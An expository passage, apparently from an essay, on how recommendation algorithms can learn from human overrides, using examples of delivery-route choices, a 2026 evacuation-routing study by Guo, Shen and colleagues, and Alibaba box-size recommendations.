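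A few careful drivers may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose nine drivers follow a 40 km route with three zone changes without checking it, when a 41 km route with one change was available. A tenth, on another round, overrides a 40 km route with three changes and drives 44 km with one. The total shortfall is now smallest at 0.5 km per change, where it is 3 km, because the nine drivers who never thought about zone changes outweigh the one who did. At 2 km per change, the least that would explain the careful driver's choice, the total shortfall is 27 km.

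Ignoring the nine would be the opposite mistake, because some drivers who follow a route have checked it and found it good. The company needs to know which drivers would have chosen a different route, and it can only find out when the recommendation differs from what the driver would have done without it.

In *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions*, Guo, Shen and colleagues (2026) model an evacuation in which a planner recommends routes to groups of travellers, who either follow them or take a familiar road instead. The planner gradually learns what makes people comply, but learns nothing from recommending the familiar road, because travellers take it whether or not they comply. Recommending an unfamiliar route therefore helps the planner learn about compliance, in addition to its effect on traffic.

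Such tests can damage trust. Guo and colleagues assume that people become less likely to comply after a diversion turns out slower than the familiar road. In simulations on a highway network in eastern Massachusetts, their planner achieved lower total costs than planners that considered only the current period, even when those planners were given the travellers' decision rule in advance. Because the travellers were also simulated, the results depend on the assumption about trust. The method also learns whether people comply, which doesn't show whether they are right to.

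Anticipating overrides can similarly cut off the data needed to correct the algorithm. Once Alibaba recommends a larger box, it no longer sees whether the packer would have managed with the smaller one. If training or softer packaging later made the smaller box practical, the new algorithm might keep recommending the larger one. Keeping a small random share of orders on the original algorithm, as the experiment did, would preserve that data but modestly increase packing time.

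A delivery company could do something similar with routes. On a few mornings, it could show the driver two plans with nearly the same score, such as 40 km with three zone changes and 41 km with one, without marking either as recommended. The driver's choice would add at most one kilometre, and even a driver who normally follows every instruction would have to choose. Some drivers would probably take whichever plan came first, so the software should vary the order.
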